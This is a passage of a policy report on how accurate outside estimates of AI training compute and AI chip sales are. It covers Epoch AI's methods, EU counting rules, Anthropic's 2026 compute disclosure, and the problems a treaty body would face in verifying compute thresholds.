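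Compute estimates for some of the largest models are among the least certain. Epoch AI also keeps a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, with slightly different labels for the certainty of each estimate. It rates its estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, 2.5×10^25 FLOP, as high-precision because it could use the parameter count and dataset size. Its estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5×10^25 FLOP, is low-precision and combines test scores with some hardware details. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5×10^26 FLOP, is speculative and based on the likely scale of Anthropic's other models and of competitors' models.

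Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the treaty body wanted to be 95% sure of a violation before accusing anyone. If a 90% interval is accurate and the true value is equally likely to fall above or below it, there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below it, so the whole interval would have to be above the threshold. The bottom of a Confident interval is a third of the central estimate, so the central estimate would have to be at least 3×10^26 FLOP. The treaty body could use the same reasoning in reverse to work out how low an estimate must be to clear a developer.

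| Epoch AI's label | Central estimate needed to be 95% sure that a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP | Central estimate needed to be 95% sure that it stayed below |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 3×10^26 or more | 3.3×10^25 or less |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 10^27 or more | 10^25 or less |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 3.1×10^27 or more | 3.2×10^24 or less |

An estimate between the two columns doesn't show whether a model is above or below the threshold. Even Grok 4, the largest known run at about 5×10^26 FLOP, would pass the test only if its estimate were in the Confident class. Claude Opus 4's central estimate is above the threshold, but its Speculative interval runs from 4.8×10^24 to 4.7×10^27. Epoch AI's note on the model gives a narrower range, from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, which also includes the threshold. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018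 and 2024, so the factor of 31 between the central estimate and either end of the Speculative interval equals more than two years of growth.

A lower limit would make the largest runs easier to identify. The MIRI draft's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, so even a Speculative estimate of 3.1×10^25 would be enough to identify a run as over the limit. Claude Opus 4 is well above that limit. The doubtful cases would then be smaller models, of which there are many more.

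### What counts as training

Two people with complete records of the same model could still get different totals if they disagree about which activities count as training. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset). If the developer started from an existing model, Epoch AI also counts the compute used to train that model.

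The EU defines training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 threshold, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but according to its *General FAQ* it bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers.

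| Compute used for | Epoch AI | European Commission (10^25 threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Existing models that the developer built on | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data (text written by AI models) that stays private | Not counted | Counted, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not counted | Not counted |
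| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training a reward model, which scores attempts in reinforcement learning | Not counted | Not counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted |

The main disagreement is over private synthetic data, and it could decide whether a model falls under a rule. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.2×10^24 FLOP, which is the total under Epoch AI's rules. Suppose also that 1 trillion of those tokens came from a second model with 200 billion parameters, and that the developer kept only one in ten of the tokens it generated. Generating text takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter per token, so producing 10 trillion tokens took another 4×10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the total is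 1.12×10^25 FLOP and the model is over the threshold. If the developer then published all the synthetic data, the same model would fall below the threshold.

Generating synthetic data can account for a substantial part of a model's training compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, though Epoch AI describes this as a relatively extreme case. Much of phi-4's data came from GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, so even Microsoft would have had to estimate how many operations were involved.

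Erben and colleagues recommended leaving most synthetic data generation out of training compute, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which parts are synthetic and which model generated them. But the AI Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in training compute, and the Commission's guidelines follow the preamble.

Erben and colleagues would make an exception for data that is useful only to the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4×10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. A similar problem arises when language models generate their own attempts during reinforcement learning. An estimate based on the number of training tokens can miss the compute used for these attempts,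 while one based on chip time includes it automatically. In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Most developers do not publish a breakdown of compute by training stage.

The Commission's guidelines also count compute for merged models differently from the study. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines include the compute behind all the combined weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could exploit their default to hide compute.

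Neither Epoch AI nor the Commission adjusts for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. This is simple, but some new designs replace most multiplications with operations that use much less energy. For one of these, BitNet, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16. A model estimated at 10^26 FLOP with the usual formula would then count as 2.7×10^24. They derived the 0.16 from energy use, so operations that use less energy count for less, whereas the Commission wants developers to count all operations equally.

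Leaving a teacher model's compute out of its student's estimate matters less if an agreement limits every training run, because the teacher's own run would count separately. But a country could keep using a teacher it had trained before the agreement took effect. Each new student could then be far below the limit and still benefit from a run that the agreement would now forbid. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute.

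Outside estimates are even less suitable for rules that depend on a ratio. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the modification took exactly 3×10^24 FLOP and Epoch AI had a Confident estimate of 1.2×10^25 for the original. The original could have taken anywhere from 4×10^24 to 3.6×10^25 FLOP, so the modification could have used anywhere from 8% to 75% as much.

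The EU's thresholds may also change. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 because the current one covers too many older models. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments have also called for an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one as of April.

The Commission lets developers estimate their own compute by any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A treaty body could set a similar standard for declarations. Before comparing a declared total with Epoch AI's figure, the body would have to subtract any compute that Epoch AI leaves out. Only the developer would have the records needed to do this for private synthetic data.

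## How accurate have training-compute estimates proved?

Developers rarely reveal a model's training compute after outsiders have estimated it, so there have been few tests of the estimates' accuracy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provided one on December 4, 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to better training methods, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

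### Anthropic's disclosure and the earlier estimates

Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, which limits what anyone can conclude about a particular estimate. Its reference to "most" models could leave out the largest ones. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute on the online forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. An upper bound also can't show that an estimate was too low.

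Anthropic's definition of training compute is at least close to Epoch AI's. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, cites a social media clarification that Anthropic's totals include post-training, which Epoch AI also counts. It is less clear how Anthropic treated teacher models, whose compute Epoch AI leaves out. Nesov suspects that Mythos 5 served as a teacher model for part of Opus 4.8's training.

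Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no Claude model from 2026. The closest is Claude Opus 4, from 2025, which has a Speculative estimate of 1.5×10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic's 2026 Opus models took about as much compute as Opus 4, and were among those below 10^26 FLOP, the central estimate for Opus 4 was at least 1.5 times the true value. But a true value below 10^26 could fall inside the range in Epoch AI's note, which starts at 5×10^25. The full Speculative interval is so wide that hardly any disclosure could have contradicted it.

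Nesov's guess, that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used about 3×10^26 FLOP, was easier to contradict. Epoch AI's Confident label would have given a guess of that size an interval that excluded anything below 10^26 FLOP. Its Likely label would have lowered that limit to 3×10^25 FLOP.

After the disclosure, Nesov posted a revised guess in backslashN's thread and applied it to Opus models that he now thinks were below 10^26. Each total in the last row is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.

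| Assumption about Opus 4.x | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training hardware | About 50,000 H100s | About 25,000 H100s |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Chip utilization when serving customers | 0.6 to 0.7 | About 0.4 |
| Resulting training compute | 3.0×10^26 FLOP | 7.3×10^25 FLOP |

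The total fell by a factor of about four. On the hardware side, half as many chips running at half the speed do a quarter of the work in the same time. On the model side, halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute. The smaller model halves it again, because fewer parameters mean fewer operations per token and, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, fewer tokens.

Utilization when serving customers has no direct effect on training compute. Nesov changed his assumption about it because he had also used Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins to judge the model's size. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, so Anthropic's margins would look too high unless its chips also ran less efficiently than he had assumed.

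Nesov changed these assumptions because the total had probably been too high, not because he had new evidence about any one of them. He spread the correction over several inputs, but someone else could have kept the 650 billion parameters and cut the training data by three quarters. The new figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement, but the statement doesn't confirm it.

### Other models

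Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is consistent with what Anthropic has said about the model, but this is not an independent test, because Epoch AI based the estimate on Anthropic's comments about the cost. In March 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Epoch AI's estimate is 3.4×10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26.

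Converting cost to compute also shows why the range is so wide. If Anthropic spent $30 million on H100s at $2 per chip-hour, it bought 15 million chip-hours, enough for 2.1×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. Doubling the budget or halving the hourly price would double the result, and "a few tens of millions" is consistent with both.

Two outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute agree closely. Epoch AI's figure is 2.1×10^25 FLOP, and *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of future compute growth, estimates about 2×10^25 from roughly 24,000 A100 chips. But OpenAI did not publish the details when it released the model, and both estimates may rest on the same leaks.

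Statements by Inflection, a rival of OpenAI, allow an indirect check of Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train. Inflection reported using 1.0×10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 and later said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, 40% would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP, less than the older and weaker Inflection-2 used. Epoch AI therefore assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least 1.0×10^25 FLOP. If that assumption and the 40% figure are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5×10^25 FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI estimated. The discrepancy is small by the standards of this field, though Inflection may have been guessing at GPT-4's compute too.

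Outside estimates of training compute differ much more for GPT-4.5 than for xAI's Grok 3. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI lists 6.4×10^25 FLOP, a low-precision figure derived from test scores. *Slowdown After 2028* starts from about 100,000 H100s and suggests 3×10^26 FLOP, nearly five times as much. At least one of these estimates must be far off, and nobody can tell which without a figure from OpenAI. For Grok 3, *Slowdown After 2028* also suggests 3×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure, which it rates high-precision, is 4.6×10^26, only 1.5 times as much.

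GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how inaccurate an estimate based on past trends can be. If OpenAI had continued its pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute, GPT-5 would have used about 2×10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much as GPT-4. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Even if GPT-4.5 took the higher figure of 3×10^26 FLOP, the trend would have overestimated GPT-5's compute by a factor of about seven or more. This compares one estimate with another, because Epoch AI did not base its conclusion on a published total.

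The most systematic check covers models whose developers published enough for a direct calculation of training compute. Epoch AI hid each model's known compute, estimated it from test scores using the remaining models, and compared the estimate with the known figure. It also repeated the check with the whole Llama 3 family hidden, so that the estimates for those models could not draw on closely related ones.

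| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (family hidden) | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family hidden) | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
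| Llama 3.1 405B (family hidden) | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. They were close for Qwen2 and the largest Llama model, and furthest off for DeepSeek-V2. Epoch AI calls such estimates "fairly speculative" but still useful. Estimates based on a model's published design are considerably more accurate, judging by how closely they match estimates based on hardware.

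The test probably overstates the method's accuracy for secretive companies, because all the developers in the test published details of their models and the estimator could choose comparison models from the same period. By contrast, Anthropic's 2026 models are newer than the models on Epoch AI's list, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

### Why recent estimates have tended to be too high

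Five of the seven estimates in Epoch AI's test were too high and two were too low. Seven estimates are too few to establish a general bias, but there are good reasons to expect overestimates for the newest models from efficient developers.

Better training methods raise test scores without extra compute, so Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute used to train Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores.

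Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, as it did with OpenAI's o1. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

Estimates based on company budgets can err in the same direction. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest could go to experiments, other models and serving customers. OpenAI's budget was also a poor guide to the size of its largest run. Epoch AI cites projections that its spending on research compute would rise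 from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, when it released GPT-5. Developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 because of experiments, even though the final run was smaller.

Other mistakes push estimates down. An outsider can miss a stage of post-training or assume too few chips, as Epoch AI may have done in its estimate for GPT-4.5. Such errors may also be less likely to come to light, because a rule that applies above a threshold gives developers a reason to correct overestimates and keep quiet about underestimates.

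That incentive doesn't explain Anthropic's disclosure well, because the company is asking for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish also acknowledged that publishing the information hurt the company competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both points are reasons to take the disclosure seriously, but a treaty body would still want to see the records behind it.

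Any correction the treaty body applied to these estimates would have to depend on the estimation method and the developer. Dividing every estimate by four might improve a guess about Claude, but it would turn Epoch AI's nearly correct figure for Llama 3.1 405B into a serious underestimate.

### What this means for a treaty threshold

If an agreement had banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the treaty body had treated Nesov's original guess as a measurement, it would have accused Anthropic of exceeding the limit threefold with models that were probably legal. The body would have avoided this mistake if it had accused Anthropic only if the whole of a suitably wide uncertainty interval lay above the threshold, but under that rule it would also have missed some real violations.

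Anthropic now considers 10^26 too high a threshold for regulation. It called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, IT之家 reports.

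Errors of this size would matter less for the largest models if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP. Nesov's old and new guesses for Opus 4.x are on opposite sides of 10^26, but both are well above 10^25. With the lower threshold, it would instead be unclear whether some smaller models crossed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that were probably below it but that it could not confidently rule out. A treaty body that relied on outside estimates would have had to investigate all 22.

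The number of models is also the main argument against a lower threshold, and is why Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its own. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios, and over 200 by 2030. Its central projection assumes the compute of the largest runs keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. Anthropic's statement covers only one company, but if other developers have also been getting better results without larger runs, the projection may be too high. A regulator might then have to lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous models, and accept the extra work.

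The same error affects the size of the secret computing cluster that a treaty body would have to find. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would take about 2.4 years to perform 3×10^26 FLOP but less than ten months to perform 10^26. If a dangerous model can be trained with the smaller amount, a cluster of that size is a much more urgent problem.

backslashN raised this concern about Plan A, a proposal that would make advances in training methods public while inspectors monitored the large clusters. If the published methods became efficient enough, someone could use them on a cluster too small for the inspectors to watch. Another user in the thread concluded that secret projects would be easier than the proposal assumes and that a pause could not last as long.

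Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which Anthropic did not specify in its statement. If training Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. A 16-chip cluster, the largest that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities, would take about 500 years to do that at 40% utilization.

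## How do public trackers count the world's AI chips?

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so outsiders usually divide chip revenue by an estimated price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Sales dataset describes a different version of this calculation for each maker, because each discloses different information. Epoch AI estimates that the makers in the dataset had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year.

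The total must be much higher by now. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extrapolating that growth gives some 16 million H100-equivalents added in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of roughly 36 million.

The number of physical chips sold by late 2025 was also about 20 million, according to Epoch AI. This is close to the total in H100-equivalents only by coincidence, because individual chips differ widely. In Epoch AI's data, an Nvidia B200 from 2024 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an older Google TPU v5e as only 0.2.

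The dataset leaves out some makers, including Meta and Microsoft (which design chips for their own use), Intel and several startups. Epoch AI thinks they together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Its reasons include supply-chain estimates and its belief that it would have heard of any other company as large as AMD. Still, a tenth of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2.

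### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Every quarter, Nvidia reports its revenue from data center computing products separately from its networking revenue. Epoch AI subtracts 1% to 5% of the computing revenue for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

For example, Nvidia's revenue from its Blackwell chips was $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. Epoch AI estimates that the first main Blackwell model sells for $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, $11 billion pays for about 297,000 chips.

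The price in this calculation is less certain than the revenue, which comes from company accounts. Press and analyst reports give prices for the H100 from $20,000 to $40,000. Some of these prices are for the chip alone and others include part of the cost of the server, and large customers get discounts.

Epoch AI handles this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random price from the plausible range and random values for the other uncertain inputs, then calculates the number of chips. It repeats this many times and sorts the results. The middle result is the estimate, and the 90% interval runs from the result that exceeds 5% of the others to the one that exceeds 95%.

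Suppose Nvidia earned exactly $10 billion from Hopper chips in 2024, and there is a 90% chance that the average price was between $25,000 and $32,000, the range Epoch AI uses for that year. The 90% interval for the number of chips sold would be 312,500 to 400,000. Epoch AI's actual intervals also account for uncertainty about how revenue divides among chip models. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimated 791,000 Hopper chips, with an interval from 676,000 to 930,000.

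The simulation accounts only for the uncertainties that someone thought to include, so a treaty body would want to compare its results with real sales figures, some of which Nvidia has provided.

### How the Nvidia estimates compare with Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped outside China through October. His slide gave 6 million for Blackwell, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so Epoch AI halves the number.

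| Through October 2025, excluding China | Epoch AI's model | Huang's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper revenue | About $126 billion | $100 billion |
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Average revenue per Hopper chip | About $29,000 | $25,000 |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million |

The Hopper chip counts are only about 8% apart, but the revenue figures differ by $26 billion. Huang may have rounded heavily. Epoch AI may also have counted revenue from server parts, other generations, or the L40, a lesser data center chip that it leaves out for simplicity, as Hopper revenue. The chip counts are close only because Epoch AI assumes a higher price than Huang's average of $25,000. At his average, Epoch AI's revenue figure would give about 5 million chips, a quarter more than he disclosed.

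Epoch AI chose that price partly with Huang's numbers in mind. In January 2026, it found that a bug in its code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug raised the estimate of Hopper chips above the number Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

This was reasonable, since a direct statement from Nvidia is better evidence than press reports about prices. But the agreement on Hopper is therefore partly built in, so a treaty body should not count that agreement as a successful test of the method.

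Blackwell is a better test, because Epoch AI did not adjust its estimate to match the 3 million chips Huang disclosed. Its estimate is about 15% lower. The uncertainty intervals do not cover the gap, since the upper ends of all the quarterly intervals in Epoch AI's January 2026 data add up to only 2.97 million. Epoch AI also thinks that the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down than up.

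Epoch AI's assumed prices imply about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue. If that revenue came from 3 million chips, the average price was about $33,000. This is at the bottom of the range for the first main model and well below the $38,000 to $49,000 that Epoch AI assumes for that model's successor. Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper versions than Epoch AI thought, or some of the revenue credited to Hopper may belong to Blackwell.

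A 15% error is small compared with the errors in training-compute estimates, but the missing 460,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. A treaty body that relied on the estimate would not have noticed if a government had hidden that many.

A simpler version of the method seems to give a fairly similar total. Epoch AI's earlier version treated every Nvidia AI chip sold in 2022 as an A100 (the generation before Hopper) and every later one as an H100. This gave roughly 3 million H100-equivalents from the start of 2022 to the middle of 2024. The detailed quarterly figures from January 2026 add up to about 2.6 million for the same period.

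### AMD and Google: less disclosure, more modeling

AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data center products, which include ordinary server processors as well as its Instinct AI chips. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate the AI share before dividing by a price per chip. AMD did disclose that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that Instinct made up 25% to 40% of the $3.24 billion in data center revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. At $12,500 a chip, that is 65,000 to 104,000 chips, a range that does not account for uncertainty about the price.

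Google's TPUs are even harder to count, because until recently Google was the only buyer and there was no market price. Google outlines the design, and Broadcom completes it, arranges production and sells the finished chips to Google. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2025 financial year. Around 65% came from custom AI processors and the rest from networking. Epoch AI attributes about 90% of the custom processor revenue to Google, which puts Broadcom's TPU revenue at roughly $12 billion.

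To get a price, Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. For the TPUv7, it puts the silicon, memory, packaging and supporting parts at $4,600 to $5,500. It assumes that Broadcom keeps 50% to 65% of the price as gross margin, so the calculation is:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin and $10,000 at a 50% margin. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price is $12,000. Outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000, and at $8,000 the same spending would have bought 50% more chips than at $12,000.

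The remaining unknown is how many TPUs of each generation Google bought. Google does not publish this, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts. In January 2026, after experts commented on its model, Epoch AI revised it to assume that Google moved to each new generation faster and that Broadcom's margins were slightly lower. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only about 5%, but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36%.

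The difference arises because newer TPUs provide much more computing power per dollar. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion buys about 370,000 of the older TPU v5e, which provide 73,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. The same amount buys only 246,000 of the newer v6e, but these provide 229,000 H100-equivalents. Moving spending from the v5e to the v6e therefore triples the computing power.

Epoch AI also recalculated the earlier quarters, as the climate rules require after a change of method. A treaty body could therefore still measure Google's growth, as long as it did not mix old and new copies of the dataset.

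### Amazon: an inference replaced by a disclosure

The largest known error in the sales data concerns Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI had no suitable revenue figure to divide, so it started from two large data center sites that Amazon had built for Anthropic (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). It estimated that the sites held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and guessed that this was around half of all those in existence. Its estimate of the total was 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In a note in its data, Epoch AI wrote that it was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million.

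In February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI's estimate had been about 1.8 times as high, and Amazon's figure was well below the bottom of its range. Epoch AI switched to Amazon's figure in March. This lowered its count by about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or around 5% of the 15 million world total that its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had reported in January.

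Most of the error came from the guess about the two sites' share. Epoch AI now thinks they had about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or nearly three quarters of the total rather than the assumed half. The data centers gave a useful minimum, but the total extrapolated from them was badly wrong. A treaty body could easily make the same mistake if it knew a country's largest data centers and had to guess how much computing power was elsewhere.

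Amazon's disclosure is also ambiguous. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the count could refer to the end of December or to early February. Epoch AI suggests these ambiguities might add an error of about 10%. It has also left out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence, and it can only estimate that Amazon produced between 200,000 and 1 million older AI chips in 2024.

The new figure is probably much more accurate than the old one. But because it comes from Amazon, a treaty body could not use it to check what Amazon tells the US government. The dataset also covers two Chinese makers, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI relies mainly on analysts' estimates for Huawei and on company accounts for Cambricon.

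### Dividing the chips among owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Owners dataset explains how Epoch AI divides these totals among companies. Among custom chips, it assigns TPUs to Google and Trainiums to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but it does not give each customer's share. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the customers' own spending.

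Epoch AI made such an adjustment to Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue. Analysts put the share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's total investment than in 2024, which seemed unlikely while Meta was expanding its AI data centers so quickly. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate to about 13%. The reasoning is sensible, but nobody outside the two companies can confirm the figure.

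For 2025, Epoch AI estimates Microsoft's share at about 21% and Amazon's and Google's at about 9% each. Across all makers' chips, it estimates that five American companies, including these three and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. It groups buyers it can't separate under "Other".

Epoch AI failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly when calculating what was left for the "Other" category in the ownership dataset, so it counted some chips twice. This inflated the dataset's world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch AI corrected the error on April 15, 2026, nine days after the dataset's launch, and the total then matched the one in the sales dataset. The sales total had never contained the error, so comparing the two datasets would have revealed it.

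A company that bought chips for a secret project would probably be in the "Other" category, along with many ordinary cloud providers and businesses. A treaty body could not use the ownership data to distinguish that company from the rest.

The company that owns chips is not always the one that uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which rents nearly all its computing power, was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google owned around 5 million, but its AI developer, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million of them. The 90% interval for DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. If an agreement limited the computing power available to each developer, the relevant estimates would be those of use, which have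 wider intervals than those of ownership.

### Location, operation and retirement

Sales figures do not show where chips are. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia and other makers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for others. The assembler can be in one country and the data center in another, so a treaty body would also need location data such as Epoch AI's customs-based estimates.

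Some sold chips may also not be running yet, because installing them can take weeks or months after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a delay of one quarter. On that assumption, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that his company could ship significantly more chips but sometimes wondered whether customers would deploy them on time, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

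If governments declared only their working chips, their declarations could together fall 4 million H100-equivalents short of the sales total without anyone cheating. An agreement could avoid this by requiring governments to declare chips on delivery. But the sales data exclude finished chips that a maker has not yet sold. A country with its own chip industry could stockpile these without affecting the estimates, so inspectors would also need to see the makers' inventories.

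Not subtracting retired chips hardly affects the world total, as Epoch AI points out, because recent sales are so much larger than old ones. In Epoch AI's data, the chips sold in 2022 add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so removing all of them would lower the total at the end of 2025 by only 1.4%.

Chip retirement matters more when a treaty body has to account for individual chips. The 2022 figure includes about 700,000 A100s, enough for more than 40,000 clusters of 16. A government could keep using some of them after reporting them as scrapped, and nobody could detect this from sales data.

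## Could a treaty body use the paid estimates of industry analysts?

To work out who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI started from estimates by commercial analysts. These firms count many of the same things as the free trackers, often sooner and in more detail, but they sell their figures to companies and investors. The public usually learns of a figure only when a journalist quotes it. A treaty body could buy the figures, but it would have to decide how far to trust them and whether it could share them.

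### What the firms sell

SemiAnalysis sells fourteen models of the AI industry, separately from its newsletter. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, an Excel workbook on AI chips and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) attached to them, is the most useful for counting chips. It gives quarterly estimates, with forecasts to 2030, of how many chips of each type ship, at what price, and to which buyers. It covers more than 85 chip types and over 60 buyers.

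SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 5,000 sites, compared with 96 on Epoch AI's list, though the model is not limited to AI sites. It estimates how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their power between training and inference in each building. Under an agreement that restricted training but not inference, a treaty body would need this split, but only the companies' own records could confirm it.

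Omdia estimates how many chips individual companies buy. TrendForce follows production closely enough to forecast delays. In late 2024, it forecast that shipments of Nvidia's GB200 server racks would not peak until the second or third quarter of 2025, according to DCD, a data center trade publication. IDC and investment banks such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan also estimate shipments of particular chips.

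### How analysts get their figures

SemiAnalysis estimates how many chips the industry could make, based on orders for silicon wafers, memory and packaging (the step that joins processor and memory). It separately tracks how many chips ship, then reconciles the two totals.

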